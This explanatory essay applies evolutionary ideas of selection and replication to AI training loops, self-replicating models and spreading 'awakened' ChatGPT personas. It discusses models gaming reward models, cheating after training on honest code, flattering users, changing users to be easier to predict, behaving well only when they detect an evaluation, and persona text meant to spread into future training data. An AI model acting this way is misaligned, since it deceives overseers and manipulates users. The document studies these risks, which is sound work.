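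Biologists have separate words for the thing that gets copied and the thing that interacts with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that Richard Dawkins calls anything that gets copied a replicator. An active replicator influences its own chances of being copied. A germ-line replicator, such as the DNA in a hen's egg but not the DNA in her wing, can have an unlimited line of descendants. Dawkins calls an organism a vehicle because it houses replicators and helps preserve and spread them.

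The philosopher David Hull defines a replicator more narrowly, as something that passes on its structure directly. He introduced the term interactor for anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. In a herd of deer, the genes are the replicators, and each deer is both a vehicle and an interactor. Here, replicator means the active kind, whose features affect how many copies there are.

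Some philosophers do not accept this scheme. James Griesemer speaks instead of reproducers, which pass physical material to their offspring. Peter Godfrey-Smith does not require shared material, only that we can tell which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and another begins. Even this looser test excludes best-of-n, because no output comes from another output.

| | Sieve | Best-of-n sampler | Dog breeder | Bacterial culture |
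|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Stones differ in size | Outputs differ in content | Dogs differ in build and behaviour | Cells differ in growth rate |
| Differential reproduction | No, stones only stay or fall through | No, one output stays and the rest go | Yes, some dogs have more puppies | Yes, some cells divide faster |
| Heredity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replicator | None | None | The dogs' genes | The bacteria's genes |
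| Vehicle and interactor | None | None | The dog | The cell |
| What decides success | The size of the holes | The reward model's score | The breeder's choice | Growth and survival in the flask |
| Kind of selection | Subset | Subset | Generative | Generative |

### An outside criterion, or success at copying

Dog breeding is artificial selection, in which a person decides which animals reproduce. Darwin used it to illustrate natural selection, and Hodgson and Knudsen stress that artificial and natural selection aren't opposites. Whether a person sets the criterion is separate from whether the selected things reproduce. A sampler and a dog breeder both apply an outside criterion, but only the breeder selects things that reproduce.

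Selection in the bacterial culture falls between artificial and natural selection. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers construct an environment and keep a population in it for many generations, without choosing which organisms breed. The organisms that reproduce most in that environment become more common.

This makes it hard to get bacteria to do something useful. Suppose an engineer wants cells that make a valuable chemical, and making it slows their growth by 5% per generation. If 99% of the cells make the chemical at the start, only about 37% still do after 100 generations, because the few cells that don't make it divide faster. Feist Lab's *Evolutionary Engineering* describes the central design problem as linking the wanted trait to the cells' fitness. The engineer could, for instance, create conditions where only cells that make the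 chemical can grow. Or the engineer could measure each colony and start the next culture from the best producers, which would be closer to dog breeding.

A best-of-n sampler doesn't have this problem, because an output succeeds by getting a high score and gains nothing from features that would help it spread. Suppose a model occasionally ends its answers with a request to pass the text on to ten friends. If the request doesn't affect the reward model's score, selection leaves it as common as before. If it raises the score, more users will see the request, but the model will be no more likely to produce it for the next query.

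A replicator variant that gets copied more often becomes more common, whatever else it does, and later variants can build on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Dawkins is especially interested in replicators that are both active and germ-line. He expects the world to fill up with adaptations that help to preserve these replicators.

Best-of-n sampling can select outputs that exploit a reward model's errors, but this exploitation doesn't improve from one query to the next because the model generating the outputs stays the same. Retraining on the selected outputs changes that model, so the effects of selection carry over to later outputs. This makes it harder to classify training loops as selecting outputs or selecting things that copy themselves.

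### From "selected for" to "aims at"

A single output can be selected for a result without trying to achieve it. An answer about wine stains has no goals, just as a book that someone chose because it was entertaining has no intention to entertain. The model that wrote the answer, however, might pursue a goal, because it can respond to its circumstances.

"Selected for" can refer to the property used to choose items or to another property that increases along with it. Price's example is a prospector who picks rocks that look rich in gold. If gold and silver occur together in the rock, the collection also becomes richer in silver, although the prospector can't see the silver. When selecting model outputs, the proxy score is like the gold, and true quality is like the silver.

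*Optimisation* distinguishes two ways in which something can become good at achieving a result. In predictive optimisation, something predicts how to achieve the result and acts accordingly, like a hacker looking for a way into a secure system. In selective optimisation, a process keeps whatever happens to achieve the result, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic without predicting its effects. Many cases mix the two. A dog breeder, for example, predicts which puppies to expect and then selects among those that are born.

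The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose raters preferred flattering replies and a model now flatters its users. Training may simply have made flattery more probable, or the model may flatter because it predicts approval. If a user makes it clear that they dislike flattery, a model that flatters out of habit would probably continue, while one that seeks approval would stop. Good behaviour can likewise come from either habit or approval-seeking.

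The essay's further claim that selection creates things that generalise fairly poorly to unfamiliar conditions is too strong as a general rule for trained models. RAFT more than doubled a model's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks that weren't part of its training data. Selection can also produce predictors, as it did when brains evolved, so a history of selection doesn't rule out aims.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, is a form of selection. One objected that it has no pool of candidates to accept or reject. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing among all the small steps available at each moment. On the first view, best-of-n is selection but ordinary training isn't, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines a selection step with a non-selective training step.

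### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use human evolution to argue that training for a goal won't reliably produce a system that wants that goal. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured humans who left many surviving descendants.
2. Humans don't care about that result as such. They care about things that once went with it, such as sweet food and sex. Given the means, they consume sweeteners without calories and use contraception.
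3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respect that matters.
4. An AI trained for some result will therefore probably end up caring about things that merely went with that result during training, and its developers won't be able to predict which things.

The first two steps refute the general inference from "selected for X" to "aims at X", since one counterexample is enough. Predicting what will happen to AI systems also requires the third step, and most of the criticism is about that step. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the book's website, defends the comparison by arguing that both processes are optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters until they get the required outward behaviour. As its title suggests, it also accepts that the two differ.

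*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes both AI training and evolution as an outer algorithm that edits an inner one. When developers train an AI to play Pac-Man, the learning algorithm edits the program that plays the game. Natural selection edited the algorithm that runs in the brain.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection and gradient descent control different things. Natural selection changes genomes, and each brain then learns from scratch over a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes a single small adjustment to the species. Natural selection doesn't correct a person who learns to want something that won't increase their number of descendants. Gradient descent directly adjusts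 the weights that produce the model's behaviour, and developers can inspect that behaviour and train again.

Pope also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares compare ancestral and modern humans. Their examples suggest a system that behaved well in its training environment and then misbehaved in a new one. But people who like ice cream grew up in a world with ice cream, so their brains learned from it. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same kind of system on different data.

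The strength of this objection depends on what counts as the trained system. If it is the brain, Pope is right that modern brains learned in modern conditions. If it is the genome, natural selection shaped an inborn liking for sugar in one environment, and that liking now operates in another. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer who designed a reward function under old conditions and kept using it under new ones. That can happen, but it differs from a finished model pursuing the wrong goal.

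The title of Pope's essay refers to the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept it well-behaved stop working. People who expect such a moment cite the rapid rise of human civilisation as a precedent. Pope attributes that rise to culture, which let people pass on learning that would otherwise have died with them. If even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers have no similar lost learning to recover, because they already use most of their computing power to train the model itself.

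However, Pope sees a risk in models that repeatedly refine their own training data. He thinks this resembles human culture more than the other routes to rapid progress do. He also considers it riskier than having AIs do research, because the feedback could move a model away from human values. He still expects the risk to be manageable, mainly because training a model to take an action in one situation mostly makes it take similar actions in similar situations.

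The experiments on traits that pass unselected into a model partly support that expectation. Most training does work roughly as Pope describes. But when Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on honest programs, it cheated more often, so "similar actions" can include tendencies that the person who chose the training data never checked for. This is direct evidence, independent of any comparison with evolution, that selecting for a behaviour can fail to produce it.

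Defenders of the comparison between evolution and AI have looked for other uses for it. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists parallels between the two. One is that adversarial attacks on models usually beat the defences against them, much as arms races are common in nature. These parallels are suggestive, but machine-learning researchers had already observed many of the effects. A stronger test would be to predict an effect from evolution before anyone had seen it in a model.

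### Selective breeding as the closer comparison

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to selective breeding instead. Developers choose the training data and the reward, much as breeders choose their animals' living conditions and which ones reproduce. A fair test of breeding is then whether dogs have the traits breeders wanted, not whether they try to have as many puppies as possible. By that standard, breeding looks fairly successful. Supporters note that dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

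Selective breeding is a better comparison for rejection-sampling fine-tuning than natural selection is, because a developer, like a breeder, decides what to keep. But a breeder has to wait for chance to produce a useful variant, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight. Unlike a dog's genome, a language model can also represent a complicated idea, such as what its developers want it to do. This might make it easier to train a model towards the intended goal, although a model can represent that goal without adopting it.

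Dogs are limited evidence about very capable systems. They live under human control, and nobody has bred an animal that could take that control away. Breeders also select on what they can observe, so they would keep an animal that was friendly only while they were watching. Selecting models by their behavior in evaluations would likewise keep a model that behaved well only when it detected an evaluation.

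### Is gradient descent a form of natural selection?

Under simplifying assumptions, mutation and selection do follow the gradient on average. Suppose an organism's genome is a list of numbers, x, and a fixed function f gives its fitness. The organism produces an exact copy and a mutant, x + m, where m is a tiny random change. One of the two survives, and the fitter one has the better chance. For very small mutations, the chance that the mutant survives is approximately

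½ + c · (g · m),

where g is the gradient of f, the direction in which fitness rises fastest, and c is a positive constant. The genome moves by m if the mutant survives and otherwise stays where it is, so the average movement is the average of m · [½ + c · (g · m)]. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, the ½ contributes nothing, because every m has an equally likely opposite. The rest averages to c · s² · g, where s² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. On average, then, the genome moves straight up the gradient.

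The derivation has six conditions:

- The fitness function stays fixed.
- The genome is a continuous list of numbers with a fixed length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
- The population never exceeds two.
- Organisms don't exchange genes.

The last two can be replaced by assuming that a larger population mixes its genes thoroughly, which prevents separate species from forming. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) also connects the two processes through an equivalence that holds in a limit.

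Critics reply that agreement on average is much weaker than equivalence. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training language models, calculates the gradient on a random batch of training examples, so its noise comes from the data. Suppose some examples push two weights up together, others push them down together, and the effects cancel overall. Stochastic gradient descent then moves the two weights together in each step, while random mutation moves them independently. Critics add that any method that compares scores at nearby points and treats all directions alike will follow the gradient on average, so the agreement is little evidence about natural selection in particular.

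The two processes also differ greatly in efficiency. In a genome of a million numbers, only about a thousandth of a random mutation's length typically lies along the gradient, so nearly all of each step is perpendicular to it. Real populations differ further because fitness depends on what other organisms do and because species split.

Supporters of the derivation answer that such details may not matter for broad conclusions, such as that both processes improve a design step by step without foresight. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what a trained model aims at. A model that has learned good habits and a model that plans to obtain a high score can score equally well, and the mathematics of how selection raises scores doesn't distinguish them.

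## When do outputs in a training loop become replicators?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is somewhere between best-of-n sampling and dog breeding, because the selected outputs help train the model that writes the next ones.

### The argument

The case for calling outputs replicators has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outputs sampled from a model vary, even for the same prompt.
2. A model trained on an output afterwards produces more outputs like it.
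3. A selection step decides which outputs the model trains on, and its choices depend on the outputs' features.
4. So some kinds of output reproduce faster than others because of features they pass on.

These are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, applied to text. If the argument works, the replicator is a kind of output rather than a particular reply. It could be a method of solving equations or a habit of opening with a compliment.

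The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Riis proves an idealised version of it: a model trained to predict the next token in a large collection of published texts ends up with that collection's next-token probabilities, or the closest ones it can represent. In his comparisons, a small neural network and a simple model that looks only at the last two words moved towards the same probabilities. A writing habit can therefore pass between quite different kinds of model.

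How much of the likeness comes from copying depends on how the new model is trained. In the wine example, best-of-2 raises answer D from 10% to 18% of outputs. If the new model starts from random weights and trains only on the selected outputs, every D it writes comes from the Ds in its training set. If developers instead fine-tune the old model, which would have given D about 10 times in 100 anyway, only about 8 of the 18 Ds result from selection.

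The comparison that separates selection from transmission also measures this heredity. If 10% of all answers and 20% of the selected answers contain a safety warning, and a model trained on the selected answers includes a warning 15% of the time, half of the difference has passed to the next round. If the new model included a warning only 10% of the time, none of the difference would have passed on, and the second premise would be false for warnings.

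### Objections

One objection to calling outputs replicators is that the loop doesn't copy any particular output. Because all outputs share the same weights, nobody can trace a new answer to a particular training example. Single outputs therefore fail Peter Godfrey-Smith's test for reproduction.

Kinds of output can still pass from one training round to the next, even if individual outputs can't be traced to particular parents. Linguists can count how many children in a school use a new slang word, for example, even though no child can say who they learned it from. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise notes that evolution can select fitter cultural phenomena as well as fitter individuals. The equations of selection can therefore be applied to the frequency of each kind of output, although these frequencies aren't enough to reconstruct a family tree.

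Shared weights cause a more serious problem when training passes on something other than what selection kept. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, training on honest programs increased cheating, so heredity for honesty was negative. The second premise can therefore be true of one feature and false of another, and a developer has to test it for each feature that matters.

A third objection is that the evolving unit is the whole model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the training of a single model as development, like an animal's growth, and series of models as the population. Such a population meets Darwin's conditions if models inherit from earlier ones with modifications and developers are more likely to copy, fine-tune or distil models that perform better as a whole.

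The paper demonstrates selection at this level with very small models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The trait under selection was a training recipe, the share of the training code that kept its brackets. Models did well if they predicted correctly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets scrambled. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. According to the paper, its assumptions are more plausible for such controlled populations than for commercial language models.

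Selection can act on outputs and models at the same time. If a developer repeatedly retrains one model, there is only one lineage of models, so any selection acts on outputs. If the developer trains ten models and keeps the best, selection also acts on models. However, heredity between models may be weak. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that advanced AI systems might design successors that have little in common with them after a single generation.

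### Breeding, or text that brings itself back

Whether outputs replicate is a separate question from what determines their success. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criterion and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment.

Retraining on the outputs that a fixed reward model scores highest is a form of selective breeding. An output may score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, but it can't change how the reward model scores the next output, and the only copies of it are those the developer keeps.

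In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue that the evolution of AI is more like domestication, because people direct it with foresight and choose traits such as docility. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They think even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI sycophantic rather than selfish, and that the danger comes from users whose AI confirms their unrealistic beliefs.

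Both arguments concern AI systems as a whole, and they are strongest where someone checks what is being kept. Text can also get into a training set without anyone choosing it for that purpose. People post generated text, websites rank it, other people repeat it, and a developer later collects it. Pleasing readers may be one of the features that help a text reach a training set this way.

Riis lists publication, ranking, moderation and the removal of duplicates among the filters between a model's output and the next model's training data. His descriptive and normative rules don't cover amplification by platforms, which can favour text for different reasons.

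A small example shows when such text would spread. Suppose 1% of a model's answers end with a request to pass them on, and people post these answers three times as often as others. Human writing never contains the request. If p is the request's share of the model's answers, m is its advantage in posting (here 3), g is the share of generated text in the next training set, and the next model learns the mixture exactly, then

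p_next = g · m · p / (1 + (m − 1) · p).

While the request is rare, it spreads only if g · m is greater than 1.

| Generated share of training data | Answers with the request after five rounds | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 0% |

Under best-of-n, the same request gained no advantage unless the reward model happened to score it highly. Here it spreads because of its effect on readers, which makes it an active replicator. Human writing limits its spread, and removing duplicates would too if people posted exact copies instead of rewordings. The numbers are invented, and Riis's work is mathematical, so neither shows how strong such effects are on the real web.

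### Users whose tastes follow the model

Outputs can also influence their own success by changing the people who choose among them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to Ferbach and colleagues' model of retraining on what users pick. They describe each output x by a list of features, φ(x), and users' current tastes by a list of the same length, w. An output's score is the overlap between the two. In each round users choose, the model retrains on their choices, and tastes then move towards the average output of the new model:

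w_next = (1 − β) · w + β · (average of φ(x) over the new model's outputs).

The constant β sets how fast tastes adapt, and it can determine which output wins. Suppose a model produces picture A 40% of the time and picture B 60%, and the two share no features. Users choose among very many pictures and at first score A higher by 0.1, so A would always win if tastes stayed fixed. If tastes move 5% of the way in each round, A is in the majority after six rounds and goes on to take over. If they move 50% of the way, users prefer B after one round, and B takes over.

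When the model trains only on its users' choices, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users' tastes match it exactly. Wei and colleagues describe the result as a lock-in, where an initial advantage grows into dominance, but they prove a narrower claim. For outputs with no features in common, their theorem applies only when one output already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces and users' tastes are already close to it. The theorem doesn't cover the early stage of the contest between A and B.

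Wei and colleagues trained an image generator on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It produced 10,000 images per round, and simulated users picked 5,000 for retraining. When users began by preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over when users began by preferring cats. But the users' tastes changed by only 1% in each round, so the initial preference still had 82% of the weight at the end. These runs therefore mostly repeat what Ferbach and colleagues found for fixed tastes, and they are weak evidence about the feedback itself. Wei and colleagues also varied the speed of adaptation and report that the lock-in persisted.

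Reference data can remove the dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that with a fixed set of real images in every round and a small enough share of generated ones, there is only one equilibrium and every starting point leads to it. With the settings of the main experiments, the proof allows generated images to make up only about one part in ten billion of the training data. They call the constants in the proof worst-case values, and much larger shares worked in practice. With 10% generated images, the ten classes stayed roughly equal whether users began by preferring aeroplanes or cats. This is partly because 90% evenly mixed real data keeps every class between 9% and 19% if the model reproduces its training set.

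The reference data need not be evenly mixed. Wei and colleagues calculated a mixture weighted towards four costly classes to keep each of them above 8%. All four were above 8% after 20 rounds, although two thirds of the training data were generated. An even mixture also worked with 20% generated data, but collecting its reference images cost about 50% more, and it failed for all four classes when half the data were generated.

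### Rewarding a learner for changing its own data

The same feedback can favour whole models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data.

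An incentive to cause such a shift can exist without affecting what a learner does, because ordinary training may never link today's action to tomorrow's easier data. Krueger and colleagues call that incentive hidden, and they tested what reveals it. In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
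|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point on the current move and subtracts a full point on the next. The researchers trained the learner on immediate reward only, so it should defect, and with an ordinary training method it did.

The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Constant cooperation earns 0 per move and constant defection earns −½, so a learner that happened to keep cooperating scored higher when the learners were compared, and the software copied it. With large populations, cooperation often took over, although every learner's own training still rewarded defection. These learners are replicators in the full sense, because the software copies their weights.

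The incentive can also show up without selection between learners. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with no population of learners. Because it usually repeated its last move, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues could remove most of the effect by swapping the learners between copies of the environment after every turn, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. The same method failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommenders more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training increased these changes only above 60% accuracy. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change users'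 interests, the experiment shows only that selection between learners can speed up that change.

A company would add a similar outer loop if it tested several chat models for a month and kept the one with the best user ratings. That model might have won because it gave better answers or because it made its users easier to please.

### Programs that descend from programs

In all these loops, outputs pass on their traits through a model's weights, which makes it hard to trace offspring to their parents. Evolutionary program search leaves the weights unchanged, so parentage stays clear. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, people supply a problem, a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores candidate programs. The software puts a few high-scoring programs into a prompt, and a language model writes a new one based on them. The evaluator scores the new program, and the software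 adds it to the store it uses for later prompts.

Each program has known parents and resembles them because their text was in the model's input. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes the language model in such loops as the source of mutations, not what reproduces. The process is breeding because the selection criterion is external.

Building on parent programs can produce programs that sampling from scratch would almost never find. Suppose a good program needs five improvements, and the model adds the next one in 1% of attempts. The model would need about ten billion attempts to write all five at once, but only about 500 if each improvement raises the score and the software keeps it.

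FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The largest set known before had 496. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), edits larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method of applying Strassen's algorithm twice. The approach suits these problems because their solutions are easy to check. If the evaluator were flawed, later programs would inherit and refine any trick that exploited the flaw. According to Hintze, later systems evolve the code of AI agents in a similar way.

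### Language models that write their successors

Hintze went further and removed the outside program that does the copying. In his experiments, a language model emits a text from which its successor is built, and that successor emits the text again. Hintze calls the text a genome. The cycle has four steps:

1. A sandbox prompts the model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes the genome, a short Python program.
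2. The sandbox runs the program, which creates a training script.
3. The script trains a new, very small model on the prompt followed by the genome.
4. The sandbox prompts the new model, which writes the next genome.

The genome is both instructions to carry out and text to copy, as in John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. Mutations occur as occasional errors because the sandbox draws every character at random from the model's probabilities.

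The first genome was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, or roughly one wrong byte in 5,000. All the other offspring failed, because almost any error breaks a program. When Hintze added comments, which Python ignores, one offspring survived with a misspelt word in a comment, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling.

Hintze tested whether selection could improve copying by starting a population of 100 from a genome whose training settings made it copy poorly. Only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Each model had a fixed computing budget for its own training and for writing offspring, and a random draw from all the offspring formed the next generation. There was no scoring, so a genome became more common only by leaving more working offspring.

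After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations explained most of the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. One made the network wider, and the other raised its learning rate. All 88 working models in the last generation carried both mutations. This was a single population, and only 7 to 12 of its 100 models worked during generations 1 to 3, so luck may partly explain how fast it improved.

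In a variant that chose parents by copying speed, the population went extinct. A mutant that barely trained its successor was extremely fast, so it took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but it left no offspring that could reproduce.

Hintze also bred replicators to play a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A table of 64 letters in each genome controlled the play. He kept the offspring with the best game score as long as it could still reproduce. The score rose from 0.475 to a perfect 1.0 in 107 steps, but other parts of the genome deteriorated. An early mutation doubled the work needed to make each copy, and it persisted because selection ignored that work. In a separate lineage, a short story stored as comments in the genome shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

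Copying can also become too accurate for evolution to continue. In another design, each model wrote a program that copied its weights directly, with small random changes. In 12 populations, mutations turned the line of code that introduced these changes into a comment, so it no longer ran. Every later copy was exact, and evolution stopped. The remaining populations died out or barely improved at the task.

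All of these models were tiny. For a realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a small general language model, and had it train a new network on samples of its own text. After 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented high-end processor, the successor copied the genome well but had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The models that could reproduce with little compute also could not write such a genome themselves. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, wrote the original ones. When Hintze gave other models the task, five leading models and two open ones of about 30 billion parameters succeeded.

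### Personas that spread between users

In 2025, several observers described text that seemed to spread in a similar way outside any experiment. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and found users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious persona in ChatGPT. These personas wrote about the same few themes, especially spirals. Many users then posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chat, or "spores", longer records meant to restore one particular persona. Some users moved a persona to another company's model.

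If a seed leads a model to write new seeds, and users post those, the text meets the conditions for a replicator without any retraining. The text is inherited through the prompt, as in program search, but users decide what spreads. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced a persona of the expected kind. That supports the first step, in which a seed affects the model's behavior, although the sample was small, Lopez judged the results personally, and unrelated mystical prompts might have worked as well.

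The personas may also be alike because they came from the same model. Lopez thinks GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT behind most cases, could produce such personas without a seed. The cases also became common suddenly in early April 2025, soon after an update to GPT-4o. Many people using the same updated model would get similar personas independently. Lopez also leaves open how far the personas share an ideology and how far they merely arrive at similar themes.

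It is also unclear whether the spread could sustain itself. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, personas went on to start projects, such as spreading seeds, in about 30% of cases. If projects were the only route to new cases, each project would have to cause more than three new cases on average to keep the number of cases from falling. A model that produces personas unprompted could keep the number up without any copying.

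One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected to the comparison with parasites because users may believe they are helping a sentient being in need, which would be misguided altruism. This objection is relevant to whether the personas harm their users, but a replicator can spread through kindness as easily as through manipulation, as charity chain letters do. The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* takes the comparison more seriously and examines what it predicts, while accepting that it doesn't hold in every respect.

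Many of the manifestos that users post for their personas are explicitly intended to enter the training data of later models. If this worked, the personas would spread through model weights as well as prompts. The stated intent doesn't show that this has happened, and a later model might produce similar personas for other reasons. A controlled test would train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes the manifestos, then compare how often each copy produces such a persona without being asked.
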